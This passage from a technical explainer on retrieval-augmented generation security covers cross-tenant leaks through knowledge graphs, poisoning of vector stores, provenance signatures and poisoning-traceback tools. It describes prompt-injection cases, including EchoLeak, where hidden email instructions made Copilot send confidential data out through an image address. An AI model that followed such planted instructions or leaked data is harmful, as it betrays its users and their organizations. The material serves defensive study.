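OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications includes an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, LLM08. It recommends using vector stores that apply detailed permissions, keeping different user groups' data strictly apart, labelling stored data by access level, reviewing datasets after combining them, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Thornton points out that the entry does not cover knowledge graphs, where a system can follow all this advice in its vector search and then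 stop enforcing permissions at the next step.

The problem arises in systems that combine vector search with a knowledge graph. Suppose an engineer at Acme asks what a login service depends on:

1. The vector search applies the engineer's permissions and returns Acme's own documents, one of which mentions a supplier called CloudCorp.
2. The program follows the link from that document to CloudCorp in the graph. The entry for CloudCorp has no owner, because several tenants mention the company.
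3. The program follows CloudCorp's other links, one of which leads to another tenant's confidential report on a security incident.
4. The report goes into the prompt with Acme's documents.

The engineer's question is ordinary, and nobody has planted anything. Thornton tested such questions on three collections: 1,000 invented documents from four tenants, 50,000 Enron emails, treating each department as a tenant, and the annual reports of 20 companies, treating each industry as a tenant.

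| Collection | Questions that retrieved forbidden items | Forbidden items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 95% | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 70% | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 9% | 0.4 |

Vector search alone retrieved no forbidden items in any collection. The differences between collections probably reflect how many names the tenants shared, which was 40 in the invented documents and 13 in the annual reports. Employees' names caused many of the leaks, but in about half of the leaking questions on the invented documents, the link was an ordinary detail such as a date or a sum of money. A company could not prevent these leaks just by removing well-known suppliers from its graph.

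Thornton's remedy applies the tenant and clearance rule again to everything the graph search reaches. This reduced the leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. The zero is unsurprising because the check uses the same labels that define a forbidden item. The experiment does establish how much leaks without the check and how little time the check adds. On the invented documents, the prompt shrank from about 110 items to 56. Some of the removed items were harmless shared names, such as CloudCorp, which failed the check because they belong to no tenant.

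The labels also have to be right. Random errors in up to 5% of the sensitivity labels caused no leaks, mainly because the tenant labels were still correct. The check gives little protection if uploaders can choose the tenant label, so the indexing program should assign that label based on the account that supplied the document.

### Permissions inside the model

Some readers are allowed to see only part of a document. For example, a hospital accountant may need the cost of a treatment from a record that also contains the diagnosis. If the search returns the whole record, the forbidden part reaches the model. The hospital could divide the record into chunks with different permissions, but that is difficult when one sentence contains both facts.

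PERMIT, a system by Sun and colleagues, controls what the model does with such a record. The researchers gave a model the same question and record under different permission rules and compared its internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing text. The rules changed that state mostly along a few directions. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 13 of 3,584 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT trains a small adjustment for each permission level and applies it along a few such directions while the model writes, without changing the model's own parameters.

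The test used medical, financial, logistics and personnel documents from a hospital system, with four permission levels for each of four jobs. Between 0% and 2.5% of answers revealed information above the user's permission level, depending on the model and settings. PERMIT's answers also scored over 18% higher than those of the best earlier method on F1, which here measures how accurately an answer gives the permitted facts.

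A rate of 2.5% is one answer in 40, which is too high if the information is a patient's diagnosis. The rate is also an average over test questions, and an attacker could keep asking until an answer leaked. PERMIT also needs access to the model's internal state, which most customers of commercial models do not have. Sun and colleagues present PERMIT as an addition to controls on the data, and it makes the most sense for records that a search filter cannot divide.

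### An outsider's instructions with an employee's rights

Even perfect permissions leave some attacks possible. A permitted reader can still copy a store by asking ordinary questions. An assistant that acts with its user's rights while following someone else's instructions is more dangerous. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks.

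*ConfusedPilot* applies this idea to Copilot. The attacker is an employee whom colleagues would not necessarily trust, but they do trust Copilot's answers. Suppose the attacker puts a sales report with false figures in a shared folder. When a manager asks Copilot about sales, it may retrieve the report and repeat the figures. Copilot can link to the documents it used, but the manager would have to open the link to check where the figures came from. The permissions have worked correctly, because the attacker is allowed to write to the folder and the manager is allowed to read it.

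EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, showed that the attacker need not be an employee. An outsider sent an email containing hidden instructions to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The recipient did not have to open it or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a related question, the search could retrieve the email along with confidential company documents. The instructions made Copilot send confidential information to the attacker through the address of an image, as in Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and said that no customers had been affected.

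No permission filter would have stopped EchoLeak, because the recipient was entitled to read both the email and the confidential documents. A correct search could therefore return them together. The harm came from combining an outsider's text, an insider's documents and a way to send data out.

In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarized emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails had confidentiality labels and company policies barred Copilot from processing them. No attacker was involved. Microsoft attributed the fault to a code error and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. That may be true, but the policies limited what the assistant could process, and a company may reasonably want that limit to be tighter than the limit on what its user can read. If Copilot cannot retrieve a confidential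 draft, an email like the one in EchoLeak cannot make it send the draft to anyone.

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which covers what data a system may read, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. They would check action control rights at the moment of the action. An assistant could, for example, be allowed to read an outsider's email and a confidential contract, but not to load images from unknown addresses or send messages while both are in its prompt. Such a rule does not depend on recognizing a hidden instruction in the email, but the program must be able to identify which text came from an outsider. For emails retrieved from an index, it can do this only if the index stores the sender with each chunk.

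## Provenance records for stored items, from 2025

The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 42 attacks that begin at the store, but only four defences that work there. Two control what enters the store. D-RAG has experts vote on new documents, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic evidence to each passage. The other two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, trace a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar imbalance, with data poisoning attacks making up 28.4% of the research they reviewed and the largest group of defences making up 14.9%.

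Xu and colleagues recommend defences that rely on signals other than odd wording. One such signal is an item's provenance, which covers where it came from, who wrote it and how programs have processed it since.

Security agencies had already recommended provenance records in May 2025, when the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. The guidance advises organizations to use trusted sources, log the path that data takes through an AI system, and have whoever changes data sign the new version. It also recommends an append-only record of changes, which people can add to but not edit. It covers both training data and data that systems use in operation, but does not specify a record for a vector index.

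### A record for one chunk

An invented record for one chunk of the article on single sign-on (SSO) might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company wiki, page 212, version 14 | Finding the original |
| Author | An editor's account in the documentation team | Finding everything else from that account |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:15 | Restoring the state before a change |
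| Processing steps | Cut into 800-token chunks; this is chunk 2 of 3 | Repeating the steps to check the result |
| Content hash | A number computed from the text | Detecting a changed text |
| Embedding model | Name, version and a hash of the vector | Detecting a replaced vector |
| Permissions | All customers may read it | Filtering searches by reader |
| Signature | A number computed from all the other fields | Detecting a changed record |

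A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 256-bit number that begins d7a8fbb3 in hexadecimal. The number begins ef537f25 if a full stop is added to the sentence.

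A hash alone does not stop an intruder who can write to the database, because the intruder can change the text and compute a new hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the record)

Verify(public key, hash of the record, signature) = valid or invalid

Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a changed record. In the example, the editor signs the article, and the indexing program checks that signature before signing the record of each chunk. The program's key has to be kept off the database server, or an intruder who takes over the server can sign changed records too.

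| What happens to the chunk | Text matches hash | Signature is valid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| An intruder changes the login address | No | Yes | Rejected |
| The intruder also replaces the hash | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The intruder restores last year's chunk and its record | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| The editor enters a false address, by mistake or on purpose | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

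A signed list of current versions would show that last year's chunk is out of date. The provenance record cannot expose the editor's false address, because it shows only who wrote the text and that the text has not changed, and both are correct here.

The vector needs a hash of its own because an intruder can change it and leave the text alone. Liu, Che and Li (2026), in *TrustRAG: Blockchain-Enhanced RAG via Committee-Based Credibility Scoring*, register both hashes for each document. (Their system shares only its name with the clustering defence.)

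### Split, embedded and summarized text

When a program cuts an article into chunks, no chunk's hash matches the article's, so each chunk's record needs the chunk's own hash, the article's hash and the position where the chunk begins. An auditor with the original article can then cut it again and compare the results. If the record names the exact embedding model, the auditor can also recompute the embeddings and compare them, allowing for tiny rounding differences between computers.

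Summaries are harder to check because a language model may word a summary of the same sources differently each time. The record should list the hashes of all the sources, the model and the prompt. The summarizing program should sign with its own key, since the editor never saw the summary.

The record can also describe how each sentence depends on its sources. *GenProve* (2026) studies models that link every sentence of an answer to source sentences and label it as quotation, compression or inference. These labels would also suit stored summaries. A program can check a quotation by comparing characters. Someone has to compare meanings to check a compression, and an inference can be wrong even if all its sources are right.

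### Lineage in a feature store

OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage, the part of provenance that traces processing steps. Each event lists a job, one run of that job, and the datasets it read and wrote. Feast can send these events automatically when engineers apply new feature definitions and when a job copies values into the online store.

For the bank's fraud model, the chain would lead from the payments table through the job that counts purchases to the online store. An engineer who finds a fault in the table can follow the chain forward and list the features that need recomputing. This helps with the undocumented links that arise when teams share features.

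Lineage events usually describe whole datasets or columns. They can identify the run that wrote the purchase counts, but not the four purchases that changed one card's count. When another program pushes a finished count to Feast, the lineage record omits the calculation behind it unless that program sends its own events. Lineage also can't expose the thief's cheap purchases, because they are real transactions.

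### Deciding what to admit

Once items have records, a program can check those records against rules before it stores the items. For the support index, it could accept articles only from the documentation team, require a second person's signature on any page that contains a login address, and hold everything else for review.

In *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), groups of experts decide which documents to store. Each group covers one subject and has its own database and blockchain, a shared ledger in which each new block is cryptographically linked to earlier ones. A member proposes a document with its sources, and the others vote without learning who proposed it. Each vote is an encrypted 0 or 1. The system adds the encrypted votes and decrypts only the total. If the document passes, it goes into the database, and hashes of the document and its sources go into the ledger.

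The experiments measured how well language models ranked documents and how the ledger and voting performed as they grew. They do not show how often experts would approve a good forgery. Liu, Che and Li have a committee score each document once so that later searches can reuse the score. They state that a high score means the committee endorsed the document, not that the document is true. Their guarantees also require enough honest participants.

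A shared ledger makes the most sense when organizations that do not fully trust one another, such as several hospitals, maintain a collection together. A company with a single wiki could get much of the same protection by keeping signed records in a log that its database administrators cannot edit.

### Giving some sources more weight

Instead of rejecting doubtful sources, a system can give them less influence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) introduced RA-RAG, which estimates each source's reliability by comparing its claims with those of other sources. It then takes a weighted vote:

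score of answer a = sum of the weights of all sources that give answer a

In the earlier example of RobustRAG's vote, three planted passages beat two sound ones. If the planted passages come from three sources weighted 0.2 each and the sound ones from two sources weighted 0.9 each, the right answer wins by 1.8 to 0.6.

In one series of tests across seven increasingly hard settings, accuracy fell from 74% to 55% for RA-RAG, from 68% to 19% for RobustRAG, and from 56% to 17% for plain retrieval. Weighting therefore helped most in the hardest settings, where equal voting failed.

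However, sources that copy a falsehood from one another can look reliable because they agree. Each weight also applies to a whole source, so a false article on the company wiki would benefit from the wiki's good record.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that keeps source reliability scores in a program on the Ethereum blockchain, where no single company can quietly change them. Several chatbot services can share the scores and send feedback that updates them. Attackers could also send false feedback to raise a bad source's score.

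### Linking the evidence to the answer

A Merkle tree lets a user check that a retrieved chunk belongs to an approved collection without downloading the collection. It combines the hashes of all the chunks into a single number, the root. For four chunks with hashes h₁ to h₄:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The service supplies h₄ and h₁₂ to prove that chunk 3 belongs. The user computes h₃ from the chunk, combines it with those two hashes and compares the result with a signed copy of the root. For a million chunks, a proof needs only about 20 hashes, because each step up the tree halves the number of groups.

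Shukla and Joshi (2025) use such proofs in Proof-Carrying Answers. As Liu, Che and Li describe the protocol, each retrieved chunk comes with a signature and a Merkle proof. The system includes a claim in its answer only if every chunk supporting the claim passes, and otherwise abstains. Last year's SSO chunk would fail because it is not in the current collection. But the protocol relies on one signer, so anyone who stole that signer's key could approve anything.

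The proofs also don't show that the host searched honestly. It could leave out the genuine article and return only weaker passages, all with valid proofs. Liu, Che and Li mention a separate system that proves the search was done faithfully. For a 37-gigabyte dataset, producing a proof took 96 seconds and checking it took three. That is too slow for a chat but may be acceptable for an audit.

Even when no one has tampered with the search, a model can cite one passage while basing its answer on another. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that this can happen even when every document is authentic and the system did retrieve every passage cited.

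One way to test a citation is to give the model only the cited sentences and see whether it produces the same answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) looks for a small set of sentences that passes this test and stops passing if any sentence is removed. A person checking the answer can then read those sentences instead of the whole document. But reproducing the answer shows only that the sentences are sufficient, since the model may have used others the first time.

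### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some planted items will get past the checks at the door. Tracing usually begins when a user reports a wrong answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which works as follows:

1. It retrieves the five stored texts closest to the user's question.
2. A language model judges whether each text tries to produce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
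3. The program removes the texts that the model flags and searches again.
4. It stops once it has found five texts that the model does not flag.

On three datasets, RAGForensics found at least 96.8% of the texts planted by two versions of PoisonedRAG and by an attack that plants instructions. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts. It still worked when attackers added a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the right answer.

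The reported error may not come from the store. To check, the program removes the flagged texts and runs the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. If the error disappears, the cause may still be a legitimate article that is out of date, because the test shows only that the texts influenced the answer, not that anyone intended them to mislead.

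RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, introduced, looks further down the search results. It gives the language model five texts at a time in order of similarity, and stops once half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first group produces it and the second does not, the program examines those ten texts. It then calculates three values for each one:

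responsibility = (similarity to the question + how well the text predicts the question + how well it predicts the wrong answer) / 3

The program puts the three values on a common scale, splits the texts into two clusters and flags the cluster with the higher average. It always flags one cluster, even when none of the texts are poisoned, so someone first has to establish that poisoning caused the error.

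In tests with nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of legitimate ones. Removing the flagged texts reduced every attack's success rate to 1% or less. In the same tests on Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed 61% to 80% of the texts from four attacks that cause refusals, apparently because those texts contained instructions that caused the model checking them to misclassify them.

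Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, do not wait for a complaint. Their method, TRACE, runs before the model answers. It measures how strongly each retrieved token affects the probability that the model will begin with a fixed phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:":

influence of token i = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | retrieved text)‖

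Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the test with those words in place of y. If influential words recur again, it raises an alarm. These recurring words often include the attacker's chosen answer.

| Method | What it needs | Detection | False alarms | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
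| RAGForensics | A reported wrong answer | 97–100% of texts planted for false answers, but 20–39% of those planted for refusals | Up to 2.7% of honest texts in its first tests | 5–17 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | A reported wrong answer | Over 99% of planted texts | Up to 3% of honest texts | About 2 seconds |
| TRACE | The model's gradients | 88% of attacked questions | 13% of questions without an attack | 1–9 seconds |

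The times were measured on different computers, RAGOrigin's on a server with eight graphics processors. RAGOrigin's fees for commercial models were at most $0.0004 per report. Chen and colleagues timed RAGForensics and TRACE with the same models, and TRACE was faster each time. TRACE's detection and false-alarm rates are averages at a balanced setting. It can be set to catch more attacks, but it then raises more false alarms.

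TRACE relies on repetition to detect planted text, so it can raise false alarms when genuine passages agree. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it raised a false alarm in 39% of tests. A single planted text would probably escape detection because its words would not recur.

All three methods identify texts but not who added them. If a flagged text has a provenance record, the company can find the account that added it and check that account's other contributions, including those that have not yet caused a complaint.

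### Removing an item and what came from it

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin rely on honest reports. Someone who reports a correct answer as wrong could cause them to flag the articles that support it. A company should therefore quarantine flagged items first, excluding them from searches but keeping them in the database. This stops the harm quickly, preserves the evidence and is easy to undo.

Suppose investigators confirm on 24 March that somebody planted the false SSO article on 3 March. The company can delete that article or roll the whole index back to its state on 2 March. A rollback also removes planted items that nobody has found yet, but it discards three weeks of honest edits. If the provenance records are reliable, the company can instead undo only the changes from the compromised account.

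Backups may still contain the article. A list of the hashes of deleted items would stop a restored backup from bringing it back, but would not stop the attacker from resubmitting it with an extra comma, which would change its hash.

The next step is to find everything derived from the article, such as summaries, cached answers and agents' notes. When a program combines facts by fixed rules, it can calculate which ones survive. *PAGR* (2026) draws on provenance semirings, which express the sources of a derived fact as algebra. Multiplication means that the fact needs both sources, and addition means that either is enough. For example:

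- Document a states that the login service runs at CloudCorp.
- Document b states that CloudCorp keeps its data in Ireland.
- Document c states directly that the login service's data is in Ireland.

The fact "the data is in Ireland" has the label a × b + c. If b turns out to be planted, the program sets b to zero, which leaves c, so the program keeps the fact. If c is planted as well, the label becomes zero and the program deletes the fact.

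A language model's summary has no such formula, so the safe course is to assume that it depends on every source and regenerate it whenever one is removed. Agents' notes and any copies of them need the same treatment. If the company trained a model on logged retrievals, it may have to retrain that model too.

When a bank corrects a purchase count, it can store the correction as a new version that points to the old one. Auditors can then see which value the fraud model received, and engineers can train the next model on the corrected value.

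Recomputation cannot undo some effects, such as an employee having typed a password into a false login page. Darapaneni and colleagues propose extending lineage from the source data through the system's decision to the action and its effects. With such a record, the company could at least identify and warn the people who received the false address.

### Origin labels on an agent's memories

An origin label records whether an agent's note came from Alice or from a web page she pasted. The program can give each source a trust level, say 2 for the company's approved instructions, 1 for the user and 0 for outside text, and apply the rule

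trust(note) = the lowest trust level among its sources

The summary of Alice's conversation drew on her question and the setup guide, so its level is 0. When the agent reads the note three weeks later, the program can allow the note as background but block any action based on it, such as adding a link to a reply. This works even if the model treats the note as true, unlike an instruction telling the model not to rely on its notes.

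The program has to assign the label, because the guide could cause a model that has read it to label the preference as Alice's own. Every copy must also keep the label. If the agent later rewrites the note, the new version must stay at level 0, however harmless it looks.

A strict rule becomes inconvenient if, for example, Alice asks for formal replies in the same message in which she pastes the guide, because her real preference also gets level 0. Saving a separate note for each source would help, but the program would need to know which source each sentence came from. Alice could also confirm the preference, which would raise it to level 1.

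Labels fail when outside text enters through a trusted route. An assistant would give level 1 to the requests in the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, unless it recorded that a link had filled in the message. MINJA's records do come from a user, so a shared memory also has to record which user each one came from and avoid applying one person's notes to another person's questions.

### Stolen accounts, open sources and old files

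The main advantage of provenance is that it does not depend on how convincing a forgery is. A signature check rejects text that an intruder planted, whether it is fluent or gibberish. To pass the check, the attacker has to obtain a trusted account or key, which is usually harder than rewriting the text.

An attacker who takes over the editor's account can still sign false articles until someone notices, and a dishonest editor can do so without breaking in. Requiring a second signature means the attacker must compromise two people, provided the second signer actually reads the change.

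If a company's staff make 200 edits a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing every edit takes almost 17 hours a day, more than two full-time jobs. The company could review only pages where a falsehood would do the most harm, such as those with login addresses, payment details or medical doses. Other pages would then have only the author's signature.

On the open web, a signature can show which site published a page, but anyone can register a site. Once someone has reviewed a page, a hash reveals any later change. It cannot distinguish an attacker's edit from an honest correction, so any changed page needs another review.

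Many companies also have years of documents with no reliable author or date. Marking their origin as unknown is more honest than signing them all in one batch, which would certify any errors or planted passages they already contain. Rejecting them all would leave the chatbot unable to answer many questions, so it is better to keep them, give them less weight and first review the ones that searches return most often.
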